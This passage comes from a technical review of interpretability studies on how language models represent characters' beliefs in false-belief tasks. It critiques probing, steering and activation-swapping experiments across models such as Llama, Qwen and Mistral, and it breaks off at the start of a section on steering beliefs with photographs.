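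The main follow-up appeared first as a workshop paper, *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (Bortoletto et al., 2024), and then in a fuller version, *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025). It covers 12 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, six from the Llama-2 family and six from Pythia. The probes read the residual stream at each layer instead of single attention heads.

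Probes could read what is true in the story from the first layers onward, with 95% accuracy even in the smallest Pythia model. It seems unlikely that so small a model infers what happened to the pitcher, so this fits the explanation about mishap words. The character's belief became readable only in the middle layers. Accuracy reached about 80% in Llama-2-13B and 60% in Pythia-12B, which was trained on far less text. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions raised the best accuracy by 20 percentage points in Llama-2-7B and by 5 in Llama-2-70B.

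The scores in early layers were often well below 50%. In the smallest Pythia model, even the best layer appears to have scored only about 20%, which means much of the improvement with size in that family is a rise from below chance. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute the low scores to overfitting. This probably happens because two versions of a story differ in one phrase but have opposite labels. If one version is in the training data and the other is in the test data, a probe that memorizes the wording will get the test version wrong. They also found that the code from Zhu and colleagues replaces any score below 50% with 50%, which hides this problem.

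They then changed the prompts in four ways. Stating the character's initial belief made the character's belief easier to read from the activations. Adding ten random tokens before the statement made it harder, as did adding an irrelevant statement. Specifying that the statement referred to the end of the story should have helped but generally didn't. Accuracy in reading what is true in the story stayed at about 95% or higher throughout.

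### Steering with the difference between answers

Bortoletto and colleagues steered their models without probes, using a method called contrastive activation addition. For each layer, they averaged the difference between the activations for right and wrong answers to belief questions:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[a(\text{story}_i, \text{right answer}) - a(\text{story}_i, \text{wrong answer})\right]$$

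During testing they added a multiple of v at every token after the prompt. The share of stories for which Llama-2-13B-chat got both versions right rose from 47% to 91%. Zhu and colleagues' head-based method raised it only to 59%.

That is a large effect and, unlike DeepSeek's, it can't be a simple preference for outdated answers. But v comes from right and wrong answers, so it may help a model choose right answers generally. Bortoletto and colleagues also tested stories in which the unexpected event changes nothing relevant, such as a musician starting to play. Steering raised every model's scores on these stories too. They take this as evidence that steering does no harm, but it also suggests the effect isn't specific to false beliefs. Their main results don't include random directions for comparison.

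Some of the unsteered scores provide little evidence about beliefs. Llama-2-7B scored 44% on true beliefs, on false beliefs and on both together in all three tasks. We would expect these scores if the model always chose the same letter and the right letter was the same in both versions of each story.

Chulo and Joshi (2026), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, applied the same method to Gemma-3-4B. Steering raised accuracy on 1,000 false-belief questions from 32.5% to 46.7%. Each question had two options, so the steered model still scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Steering corrected 217 answers, so it also turned about 75 correct answers into wrong ones. Since the test included no true-belief questions, a stronger preference for the outdated answer would have produced the same gain.

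Chulo and Joshi mainly wanted to know what else changed with steering. They trained probes for 45 "cognitive actions", such as questioning or perceiving emotion, on short first-person texts that Gemma itself had written. They then counted how many of 11 layers each probe detected its action in. With steering, the count for perceiving emotion rose, by 1.73 according to their results section and 2.23 according to their abstract, while the count for questioning fell. They conclude that emotional processing mediates the improvement.

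The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that emotional processing mediates the gain. The researchers computed steering vectors for layers 14 to 30 and read the probes in layers 10 to 20, so steering could have changed the probe readings directly. A random vector might have changed them too, but the researchers don't report testing one. To show mediation, they would have to steer the model while holding the emotion readings constant and check whether the gain disappears.

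### Videos and real negotiations

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to models that process video. Its dataset, GridToM, has 1,296 pairs of videos and texts in which two agents move between three rooms on a grid. An agent behind a closed door can't see what happens on the other side. In LLaVA-Next-Video, probes on many attention heads from the middle layers to the last could predict the label, and steering those heads raised the model's scores.

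But the label differs from the one in the text studies. Li and colleagues counted an example as true only if it had both the right perspective and the right belief. A probe can therefore reject many false examples by detecting the wrong perspective, without reading a belief. This may be why so many heads did well here when only a small group did in Mistral.

Mental states are harder to read from activations when the text is a real conversation. In *Beyond Words*, Jafari, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried to recover people's mental states from Llama-3 activations on dialogues in which two people divide food, water and firewood for a picnic. In the middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, linear probes were right about 10% of the time for one negotiator and 23% for the other. If the task is to rank the three items by priority, random guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

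A second language model, trained to answer questions from the same activations, reached 62% and 70%. The activations therefore seem to contain the information in a form that a linear probe can't read. But such a powerful decoder may do some of the reasoning itself, so its success is weaker evidence that the first model had already worked out what the negotiators wanted.

### Readable does not mean used

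Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, has the most thorough controls in this line of work. It was published in July 2026 and concerns the intentions of the person writing to the model. Someone shares a birdhouse they have built and wants either recognition or criticism. The last sentences are identical in both cases, and only an earlier clause, such as a request to be blunt, shows which they want. These are the controls and their results for Qwen2.5-3B:

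| Control | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Assign the labels at random, then train and test again | At most 61% |
| Bag of words | Predict the label from the words alone, ignoring their order | 48% |
| Held-out phrasings | Train the probe on seven wordings and test on an eighth | 74% at layer 6, 100% at layer 24 |
| Matched random directions | Steer with 48 random directions of the same size | Largest effect 13, against 14 for the real direction |

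Shuffled labels measure how well a probe can do by luck. They can't reveal whether a probe relies on a misleading cue, because shuffling breaks the link between the label and every cue. Bortoletto and colleagues used this control, and a test with fewer dimensions, to argue that their probes don't rely on spurious correlations. Neither control would detect a probe that recognizes words for mishaps.

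A bag-of-words baseline would show how much of the probe's accuracy could come from wording alone, but neither they nor Zhu and colleagues report one. When the wording gave the intention away, Kwon's probe scored 100% at every layer tested. With held-out phrasings, accuracy started lower and rose with depth, which is more consistent with the model computing the intention.

Random directions are a control for steering, as shuffled labels are for probes. The random and real pushes must be comparable in size, because a larger push changes more answers. Zhu and colleagues scaled each push to the spread of activations along its own direction, so their random pushes may have differed in size from the others. Kwon matched the sizes. The effect in the table is how many of 24 replies gave feedback when steering toward criticism, minus how many did when steering toward recognition. In two models, the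 real direction had a larger effect than all 48 random ones, but it exceeded the largest random effect by only one reply in each model.

For another contrast, probes detected with 71% to 86% accuracy whether someone wanted sympathy or a solution. But steering along random directions changed the replies as much as steering along the probe's direction. An intention can therefore be readable from a model's activations even when steering along that direction has no specific effect.

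In Qwen2.5-3B, the wish for recognition was perfectly readable at layer 24, but steering there barely changed the replies. Steering at layer 28 raised the share of replies without unwanted feedback from 65% to 100%. Kwon concludes that models represent intentions more reliably than they act on them, and found a clear gap of this kind in three of six models.

The gap depends partly on definition, since a model can make a friendly suggestion without ignoring what the person wanted. Before steering, the two smaller Qwen models gave feedback to 77–80% of the people who asked for it and 35–40% of those who only wanted recognition, so their replies already depended partly on the person's intention. Steering also reduced the share of people who got the feedback they had asked for, to 7% in one model and 12% in the other.

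Successful steering shows that a direction can influence the model's answer, but not that the model normally relies on it. Interchange interventions, which copy in activations from real runs, test this reliance more closely.

### When an internal state counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like. All are matters of degree:

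- Accuracy: the readings are mostly correct on questions where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: the readings fit together. If "Paris is in France" reads as true, its negation should read as false, and a paraphrase should read as true.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading works across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the state guides what the model does.

They argue that accuracy alone is too weak because many properties coincide with truth in a dataset. In earlier work, they examined a probe that was over 80% accurate on common facts, but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% once the data included negated sentences. Coherence alone is also too weak, since "most Westerners believe this" could be about as coherent as "this is true".

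Herrmann and Levinstein wrote these conditions for a model's own beliefs about the world. Noor's belief is one that the model attributes to a character, and the model can represent it without sharing it. The conditions still apply fairly well if accuracy means being right about what the character believes or wants.

| Study | Accuracy | Coherence | Uniformity | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Moderate | Tested only on pairs of rival statements | Partial: steering transfers between tasks | Partial: the character direction alone has no effect |
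| Bortoletto and colleagues | Moderate to high in Llama-2, low in most Pythia models | Poor: irrelevant changes to the prompt lower accuracy | Steering transfers between three tasks | Large effect, no random directions in the main results |
| Li and colleagues | High, but for a merged label | Not tested | Probes also tried on a second dataset | Steering raises scores |
| Chulo and Joshi | No belief probe | Not tested | Not tested | Unclear: false-belief questions only |
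| Kwon | High for recognition or criticism | Good across phrasings | Mixed: 63% to 83% between warm and neutral messages | Clear in three of six models, with one failure on another intention |

None of these studies shows that all four conditions hold for a character's belief. The evidence on models' own beliefs is more complete. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four and found strong accuracy and reliable steering effects, but only moderate coherence. Probes trained on varied data yielded directions that worked across subjects. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) also found little exact coherence, and treats departures from it as something to study rather than a reason to abandon the idea of belief.

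Coherence would be fairly easy to test for characters' beliefs. Researchers could take a probe trained on statements such as "the pitcher contains oat milk" and apply it, without retraining, to "the pitcher does not contain oat milk" and "there is oat milk in the pitcher". If the probe reads Noor's belief, its output should reverse for the first statement and stay the same for the second. The failure on negated facts is a good reason not to assume that the probe would pass this test.

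## Tracing belief tracking by swapping activations

In an interchange intervention, researchers copy an activation from the model's run on one story into its run on another, after predicting how the swap should change the answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used these swaps in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* to follow a belief through a model from the story to the answer. They found that the model tracks who filled which container largely by the order in which the story mentions the characters and containers. Steele and colleagues used swaps to find where a model separates what a character believes from what is true.

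### A swap with three possible answers

Prakash and colleagues first posted their paper in May 2025, and a longer version appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. They mainly studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, using pairs of stories such as these:

| | Original story | Second story |
|---|---|---|
| First event | Bob fills a bottle with beer | Carla fills a cup with tea |
| Second event | Carla fills a cup with coffee | Bob fills a bottle with water |
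| Question | What does Carla believe the cup contains? | What does Carla believe the cup contains? |
| Right answer | Coffee | Tea |

The researchers run the model on both stories. They then run it on the original again, but at one layer they replace the vector at the last token with the vector from the same place in the second run. The new answer depends on what that vector contained:

- Coffee: nothing that changes the answer.
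- Tea: the answer itself.
- Beer: the answer's place in the story. Tea is the first drink in the second story, and the first drink in the original is beer.

The model answered "beer" almost every time when the swap was at layers 34 to 52, and "tea" when it was after layer 56. So the last token first holds something like "the first drink" and only later the drink itself.

"Beer" is much better evidence than "tea" because it is the right answer to neither story, so simple copying can't explain it. Copying can explain "tea", since the model produces its answer from the last token's final vector. Copying that vector late enough has to bring the second story's answer with it, however the model worked that answer out.

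The answer "beer" could still come from damage. If the swap only suppressed "coffee", the model might choose "beer" because it is the only other drink in the story. That seems unlikely to happen almost every time across so many layers, and to stop just before the answer becomes "tea". Prakash and colleagues also tested a different model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks. These stories have two wrong drinks, so suppressing the right one wouldn't be enough to produce the predicted answer. The results fitted the same mechanism.

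### Scoring a hypothesis

To score a prediction like this, researchers write their hypothesis as a small algorithm with named variables, such as "place of the answer" and "answer". They make the same swap in the algorithm and in the model, then compare the outputs. The score is called interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[M_{A\leftarrow c_i}(o_i) = H_{A\leftarrow c_i}(o_i)\right]$$

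Here $o_i$ is an original story and $c_i$ is its partner. M is the model's answer to the original after the researchers replace the activations thought to hold variable A with those from the partner. H is the algorithm's answer to the original after they replace the value of A with its value from the partner. The bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. If the model's answer matches the algorithm's for 76 of 80 pairs, the IIA is 95%.

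Each score is for one variable at one layer and one token. At the last token in layer 40, "place of the answer" scores close to 100% and "answer" scores close to zero. In layer 60, the two scores are reversed.

Each experiment uses 80 pairs, so even with a perfect score, the true rate could be about 96%. Prakash and colleagues also left out stories that the model got wrong, so the scores are evidence of how the model works when it succeeds, but not of why it makes mistakes.

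### Swapping a few directions

Each vector in Llama-3-70B has 8,192 numbers, and replacing all of them swaps everything the model has stored at that token. Researchers can narrow this down by swapping only part of the vector, but the right part is rarely a set of single units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network of two units whose output should be "yes" only if both of its inputs are 1:

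$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2 \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

The output is "yes" if the two units add up to more than 1.8. With inputs 1 and 1, the units are 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, so the output is "yes". With inputs 0 and 1, the units are −0.34 and 0.94, which add up to 0.60, so the output is "no".

Suppose we want to copy only the first input from the "yes" run into the "no" run. Both inputs should then count as 1, and the output should become "yes". Copying the first unit gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and copying the second gives 0.94. The output is still "no" in both cases because the first input is spread across both units, in the proportion 0.94 to 0.34. If we copy only the component along that direction, the units become 0.60 and 1.28, and the output is "yes".

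In a large model, nobody knows the direction beforehand, so Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, learns it. The method rotates the vector into new coordinates, swaps some of them, and rotates the result back. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the swap produces the answers that the hypothesis predicts, while the model's weights stay fixed.

Prakash and colleagues use a related method. They collect 500 activations at a given layer and token, find the main directions along which these vary, and learn which of those directions to swap:

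$$h_{\text{new}} = P h_c + (I - P) h_o$$

The vector $h_o$ comes from the original story, and $h_c$ comes from its partner. P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the chosen directions, and I − P keeps the rest. Training rewards a higher score for the predicted answer and penalizes every extra direction. The researchers train on 80 pairs of stories and check the result on 80 others.

For the last token, 20 directions were enough to swap the place of the answer, and 33 to swap the answer itself. In the first version of the paper, Prakash and colleagues reported subspaces of 9 and 30 dimensions for this experiment, so the exact sizes shouldn't be taken too seriously. Training a subspace to produce a predicted answer may also find one that the model doesn't normally use. But the main findings don't depend on this training, because swapping whole vectors gave the same pattern.

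### How a lookback works

The stories come from CausalToM, a dataset that Prakash and colleagues built from templates, with 103 names, 21 objects and 23 contents. Existing tests didn't suit them because changing one detail often makes the rest of a story incoherent. For example, if a BigToM story depends on someone opening a floodgate, the flood no longer makes sense when the gate stays shut. In CausalToM, they can change any character, container or drink separately. The containers are opaque, and the model must answer "unknown" if a character has no belief about what one contains.

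According to Prakash and colleagues, the model first gives each character, container and drink an ordering label, which records whether it is the first or second of its type. In the original story, Bob, the bottle and beer are all first, while Carla, the cup and coffee are all second. The model then uses these labels in a process the researchers call a lookback. It puts one copy of a label, the address, next to information it may need later, and another copy, the pointer, at a later token. An attention head at the later token finds the address that matches the pointer and retrieves the information stored there.

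Attention heads match the pointer to an address by taking their dot product. Suppose the model represented "first" as (1, 0) and "second" as (0, 1), and joined the character's label to the container's. The address at "beer" would be (1, 0, 1, 0) and the address at "coffee" would be (0, 1, 0, 1). A question about Carla and the cup would produce the pointer (0, 1, 0, 1). Its dot product is 0 with the address at "beer" and 2 with the address at "coffee", so the head would read from "coffee".

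If the question is what Bob believes the cup contains, the pointer is (1, 0, 0, 1), and its dot product with each address is 1. Neither address matches completely, which is correct because Bob doesn't know what is in the cup. But the published algorithm gives an answer only when an address matches, so it doesn't explain how the model arrives at "unknown".

The model uses two lookbacks to answer the question about Carla. The binding lookback finds the label of the right drink, and the answer lookback uses that label to find the word. These are the steps in Llama-3-70B:

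| Layers | Token | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 34 | Names and containers in the story | The vectors hold the labels for "first" and "second" |
| 33 to 38 | "Beer" and "coffee" | Each drink's vector holds its own label and those of its character and container |
| By 34 | Question, then last token | The labels for Carla and the cup reach the last token, where they point to "coffee" |
| 34 to 52 | Last token | The vector holds the label "second drink" |
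| 52 to 56 | Last token | The model uses this label to look up the word |
| After 56 | Last token | The vector holds "coffee" |

Looking things up twice makes sense because the model reads the story before the question. While it processes the story, nothing indicates which drink the answer will require, so it stores labels with all of them and retrieves one later.

Two other experiments support the binding step. In one, the partner story has the same two events in reverse order, so the right answer to both stories is "coffee". The researchers replaced the vector at "beer" with the one at "beer" in the reversed story, and did the same for "coffee". Each replacement came from the same word at a different place in the story, but the model's answer changed to "beer", most reliably when the swap was at layers 33 to 38.

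In the other experiment, the researchers swapped the vectors at the characters and containers. If the rest of the model can respond to the swap, the pointer and the addresses change together, so they should still match and the answer should stay the same. If the vectors at the drinks are also held fixed, only the pointer changes, so the answer should become "beer". Both predictions were right, and the change to "beer" appeared at layers 20 to 34. General damage from the swap would probably not produce this pattern.

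Models may use more than ordering labels to find such pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes another kind of pointer, which the model copies from a word to its partner and later uses to find the original word.

### What a character can see

Some CausalToM stories add sentences about who can observe whom. In one example, Carla fills a cup with beer and Bob fills a bottle with coffee, and neither can observe the other. The model correctly answers that Carla's belief about the bottle is "unknown". In the partner story, the bottle contains water and Carla can observe Bob. Replacing the first story's information about who sees whom with the partner story's should make the model answer "coffee", which is not the correct answer to either story.

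| Where the researchers swap vectors | Layers at which the answer becomes "coffee" |
|---|---|
| The sentences about who can observe whom | 10 to 23 |
| The question and everything after it | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onward |

Neither swap works on its own between layers 24 and 31. Prakash and colleagues propose that a third lookback, the visibility lookback, takes place in these layers. The address is in the sentences about who can observe whom and the pointer is in the question, so changing only one creates a mismatch.

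The results fit this explanation, but they also fit others. If the model copied the information across gradually, each place might hold only part of it in the middle layers, and neither swap alone would be enough. Swapping both would work under almost any explanation, because the two swaps together replace all the tokens involved.

It is also unclear what the visibility lookback retrieves. When the researchers blocked attention from the second of these sentences to earlier ones, the swap worked less often. They suspect that the lookback retrieves the ordering label of the character being watched, but couldn't confirm this with only two characters.

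### Other models and BigToM

Prakash and colleagues tested 15 models, and only three answered more than 80% of the questions correctly both with and without sentences about who can see whom: Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The same swaps gave similar results in all three, although the researchers learned subspaces only for Llama-3-70B. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 72% right without those sentences and 31% with them. Smaller models like those in many of the ablation studies may therefore solve belief questions differently, or fail to solve them.

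All three models could handle three-character stories with no information about who sees whom, but none could do so consistently when the characters could watch each other. The researchers could therefore check only the binding and answer lookbacks in three-character stories, and they did so only in Qwen2.5-14B.

They also repeated some of the swaps in Llama-3-70B with BigToM, the source of the story about Noor and the milk pitcher. In one pair, the original story mentions oat milk and then almond milk, and the answer to its question is "almond milk". The other story is unrelated, and its answer, "thrilling plot", is the first of its two possibilities. Copying the last token's vector from the unrelated story at layers 33 to 51 changed the original answer to "oat milk", and copying it after layer 59 changed the answer to "thrilling plot". These layer ranges are close to the ones for CausalToM.

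However, the directions involved were quite different. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the model stores the same kind of label in different subspaces for the two datasets. But in Noor's story the first milk is also the outdated one, so the swap may have carried "the belief is out of date" rather than "the answer comes first", which could explain why the subspaces differ. Sahin and colleagues connect their results to the lookback mechanism and report a similar out-of-date signal for both photographs and beliefs.

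### Nobody in CausalToM is wrong

The characters in CausalToM fill each container once, and nobody changes the contents afterwards. A character either knows what is in a container or has no belief about it. Every correct answer other than "unknown" therefore matches the container's actual contents. Prakash and colleagues say their results cover partial knowledge and false beliefs, but only the BigToM stories contain false beliefs.

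The model's answer depends on who filled the bottle as well as what is in it. If a story has David in place of Bob, the model answers "unknown" to a question about Bob's belief. Copying in Bob's vector from a story that includes him changes the answer to "beer". But the model could use the same lookbacks to answer questions about who ordered which meal, or which key opens which door.

The instructions also make the task easier by telling the model that characters form beliefs only by doing something or observing it. The model still has to apply this rule, but the experiments don't show that it would do so without being told. A false-belief task normally tests partly whether a child has worked this rule out.

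### One slot for the color, two routers for the question

In Steele and colleagues' stories, a character's belief differs from reality. In the main version, Anna believes the cup is blue, but it is red. The model has to complete either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". In another version, the model has to infer the belief. Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna paint it, so the model should infer that Carol thinks the cup is blue.

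The researchers used distributed alignment search to learn small subspaces in models from three families (Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2). They distinguish a value slot at the color word, which holds the color, from a router at the last token of the question, which selects whether the model answers with the color Anna has in mind or the real one.

They first tested whether stated and inferred beliefs use the same slot. They trained a subspace to change the model's answer for stated beliefs and tested it on inferred beliefs, then did the reverse. In the base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, a subspace kept 74% to 97% of its effect when applied to the other type of belief. A random subspace had no effect. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a subspace trained on stated beliefs kept only 47% of its effect when applied to inferred ones, compared with 89% in the other direction.

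The two subspaces are far from identical, though. Each has eight dimensions, and the three closest pairs of directions have cosines of 0.53 to 0.59, so even these are more than 50° apart. Steele and colleagues call these three dimensions a shared core, but it might be more accurate to say that the subspaces overlap enough for each to control most of the other's answers.

They then tested whether the slot distinguishes belief from reality. A subspace trained to change the answer about Anna's belief kept 89% to 95% of its effect when the question was about the real color. So the slot seems to hold a color whether it is the real one or only the one Anna believes. This isn't very surprising, since a subspace that represented "blue" wherever the word appeared would do the same. The result also held for materials, but a subspace could represent material words in a similar way.

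By contrast, a probe on the color word could classify perfectly whether the word came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality, but the model doesn't use this information to choose between the two colors.

To find what does make the choice, Steele and colleagues copied part of the activation from a text about a belief involving another object in a third color, say a green bowl. They put it into the last token of "The cup is", which the model normally completes with the real color, red. The answer changed to "blue", the color Anna believes the cup to be, and not to "green", as it would have if the copied part carried a color. Copying from a text about reality had the opposite effect on a question about Anna's belief, changing "blue" to "red". Both swaps worked in every test case, and the donor's color never appeared. As with "beer", neither the original question nor the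 donor text would have produced the resulting answer.

The routers for belief and reality are largely separate, since each has little effect on the other's questions:

| Model | Slot: effect kept between belief and reality | Router: effect kept on the wrong type of question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95% | Up to 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 89% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 87% | Up to 1% |

Before running the Mistral and OLMo-2 tests, the researchers decided that a router would count as separate only if it kept 30% or less.

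They also removed the routers from ordinary runs, without copying anything in, to test whether the models need them. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief router cut accuracy on Anna's belief from 96% to zero, and removing the reality router cut accuracy on the real color from 100% to 2%. Removing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect. The results were similar for Qwen2.5-7B, although its accuracy on beliefs was only 60% before the removal.

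In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a belief router trained with the word "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced", which suggests that it doesn't simply respond to that one word. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) reports that one kind of router works for fiction, counterfactuals and the past as well as belief.

### Controls for recency and copying

A model could get many of these questions right just by naming the last color in the text, so Steele and colleagues put the sentences in random order and reported accuracy separately for each order. When Carol saw only one of two painters, Qwen2.5-3B was right 87% of the time, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between the two orders. The 7-billion-parameter models did well in either order, so the researchers studied only models of at least that size.

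Stories with two colors also rule out simple copying. Base models needed four solved examples to reliably answer questions about both belief and reality. These examples used different verbs and sentence patterns from the test, so the models couldn't learn which sentence to copy from.

One control failed in the Qwen models. Adding a signal for "belief" to a question that already asks about a belief should change nothing, but it sometimes disrupted the answer. The researchers think the texts they copied the activation from put the model in a slightly unnatural state. In Mistral, the router did hardly better on this control than a random subspace, so the result is inconclusive. The copied activation probably contains more than an instruction to report the belief.

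### From seeing to believing

What a character could see affects the model's answer only when the model has to infer the character's belief. When Steele and colleagues edited the text to change which painter Carol saw, the answer changed in about 99% of cases in both Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. When the text stated a belief outright and they added a sentence about who saw what, the answer stayed the same in 100% of cases for Qwen and 95% for Mistral.

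In a smaller test with GPT-4o-mini, the story stated a character's belief about an object's color, and then someone painted the object a different color. If the character saw this happen, the model gave the new color 91% of the time. If the character didn't see it, the model gave the color in the stated belief 84% of the time. So the model wasn't simply giving the last color mentioned or always repeating the stated belief.

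Steele and colleagues propose that a lookback like the one Prakash and colleagues describe fills the slot when the model has to infer a belief. But they didn't trace that step inside the model. As they acknowledge in a summary, they haven't linked the step to particular attention heads, and they place the slot and routers only within a broad range of layers.

We know least about how a model gets from what someone saw to what that person believes, which is the step that looks most like theory of mind. Prakash and colleagues found where information about visibility affects the answer, but they did not establish exactly what the model retrieves. Steele and colleagues showed that the answer depends on this information without showing how.

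Research on recursive beliefs is also at an early stage, and each result comes from only one model. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a recursive belief, such as what Anna thinks Ben believes, seems to use the same slot as a simple belief. A separate experiment on Qwen2.5-14B found a different router for recursive beliefs.

### Which step at which token

These studies test what a model has computed by a given token and layer, rather than which units respond most to stories about minds. In Llama-3-70B, for example, the vector at "coffee" holds the labels for Carla and the cup at layer 35. The last token holds the label for the second drink at layer 40 and "coffee" itself at layer 60. Answering the question requires all three, but none is a general location for beliefs.

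A localizer could easily miss these steps. If the belief stories and photograph stories vary the order in the same way, a unit that represents "first" or "second" would have about the same average activation for both. Its t-value would then be near zero, even if the model couldn't answer any belief question without it. Recording only at the last token would also miss the labels that the model stores at each drink's tokens.

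Ablation can show that such a unit matters, but not what it does. If the units that Tsvilodub and colleagues disabled help match containers with their contents, that would partly explain why entity tracking also got worse.

The stories have to be very simple to get this much detail, because swapping activations requires pairs that differ in known ways, with a predictable one-word answer. Prakash and colleagues use four templates, and Steele and colleagues use three, with four colors. Neither study tests whether a model can predict what a character will do because of a belief, as the question about Alice and the taco truck does. The mechanisms could work differently in longer stories, or when a belief depends on what someone wants or has heard from others.

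A modest next step would be to add stories to CausalToM in which a character holds a false belief. For example, Bob could fill a bottle with beer and leave, and Carla could then replace the beer with water. The model would have to link both drinks to the same bottle and choose between them, which would require a lookback and a router to work together. Varying whether the story mentions Bob's beer or Carla's water first would also show whether the last token encodes the order in which the drinks are mentioned or the fact that Bob's belief is out of date.

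## Whether the mechanism is about minds at all

To answer a false-belief question, a model has to detect that a character's belief is out of date. Photographs and copied files also go out of date, so the mechanism that detects this may not be specific to minds. In a November 2026 paper, Sahin and colleagues compared belief stories with photograph stories and short computer programs, and found that largely the same attention heads affected the answers in all three. This is strong evidence that models reuse general mechanisms for the last steps of the task, but much weaker evidence that they have no mechanism specific to minds.

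### Three explanations

Sahin and colleagues consider three explanations of why models pass false-belief tasks:

- Machinery for minds: some components specialize in what people believe, so they should matter for belief stories and much less for photograph stories.
- Memorized stories: the model learned the plot of Sally-Ann stories, and the usual answer, from its training text. The components it uses should then depend on the conventions of such stories.
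- General tracking: the model keeps an earlier version of a fact apart from the current one, whether a person, a photograph or a file holds the earlier version. The same components should then matter in all these cases.

Photograph stories test whether the machinery needs a mind. But they are still stories in which somebody moves a truck, so a memorized plot might help with them too. The programs have no plot, people or places. Shortened, a pair looks like this:

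| | Copy | Alias |
|---|---|---|
| Make a list | `a = ['D', 'R', '8']` | `a = ['D', 'R', '8']` |
| Make b from it | `b = a.copy()` | `b = a` |
| Change the second item | `a[1] = 'S'` | `a[1] = 'S'` |
| What is `b[1]`? | R | S |

The copy is a separate list, so it keeps its R when the original changes. The alias is a second name for the original list, so it shows the change. The copy corresponds to Alice's outdated belief, and the alias to a belief she has updated.

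### Measuring one head at a time

The researchers ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on pairs of prompts, a source and a target. They copied one attention head's output at the last token from the source run into the target run and measured how far the answer shifted. In every example below, the target is the story in which Alice misses the truck's move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane, so the right answer is Elm Avenue. The swap should push the model toward Juniper Lane if the head carries the information listed in the last column.

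| What differs | Source story | Right answer to the source | What the head carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the belief is outdated | Alice watches the truck go from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue | Elm Avenue | Whether the belief is outdated |
| The answer | Alice misses a move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue | Juniper Lane | The answer |
| Both | Alice watches the truck go from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane | Juniper Lane | Either |

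They measured the push with a causal mediation score, which they took from Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*:

$$s = \left(f(p^*)[y_{\text{causal}}] - f(p^*)[y_{\text{tgt}}]\right) - \left(f(p)[y_{\text{causal}}] - f(p)[y_{\text{tgt}}]\right)$$

Here p is the target prompt, and p* is the same prompt with one head's output replaced. The logit f(p)[y] is the model's raw score for answer y, before scores are converted to probabilities. The right answer to the target is $y_{\text{tgt}}$, and $y_{\text{causal}}$ is the answer that the hypothesis predicts after the swap. Suppose the logits are 20 for Elm Avenue and 14 for Juniper Lane before the swap, and 18 and 15 after it. Juniper Lane's deficit shrinks from 6 to 3, so the head scores 3, even though the model still answers Elm Avenue.

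Repeating this for all 1,920 heads gives a profile for each kind of pair, with one score per head. The researchers averaged the story scores over three settings: the taco truck, a woman who dyes her hair without telling a friend, and a library book that a librarian reshelves.

### Divergence heads and answer heads

When only the status of the belief changes, the heads that matter cluster in layers 29 to 35. Sahin and colleagues call them divergence heads, because they seem to detect that a representation has diverged from the world. The heads that matter when only the answer changes come later, in layers 36 to 46. The two profiles correlate at only 0.21.

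When both things change, a head's score is close to the sum of its divergence and answer scores. Across all heads, this sum has a correlation of 0.98 with the combined profile, compared with 0.81 for the divergence profile alone and 0.72 for the answer profile alone. In Gemma-2-27B, the sum's correlation is 0.99. This suggests that the model handles the two jobs largely separately and that few heads matter only when both things change at once, but it doesn't show whether either job concerns minds.

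The answer heads aren't specific to minds. Their profile correlates at 0.91 with the profile for stories that only ask where the truck is. Yang and colleagues also found late heads that retrieve the answer in Llama-3-70B on a task with no story, in which the model is given arbitrary tokens in a pattern such as ABA and has to complete another example of the pattern.

For the divergence heads, the question is harder. These are the correlations between the profiles from different tasks:

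| Tasks | When divergence changes | When the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and photographs | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Beliefs and code | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Photographs and code | 0.85 | 0.72 |

A correlation of 0.76 is high, but it leaves about 40% of the variation between heads unexplained, and some of that could be specific to beliefs. However, the divergence profile for beliefs is closer to the one for code than to the one for photographs. If the belief profile were unusual because beliefs involve minds, it should differ from both. So at least part of the difference between the belief and photograph profiles probably comes from something about the photograph stories.

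The number of heads with a significant effect also doesn't settle whether the mechanism is about minds. In Qwen, more heads pass the threshold for beliefs than for photographs (49 versus 19), but in Gemma fewer do (38 versus 47).

### Steering beliefs with photographs

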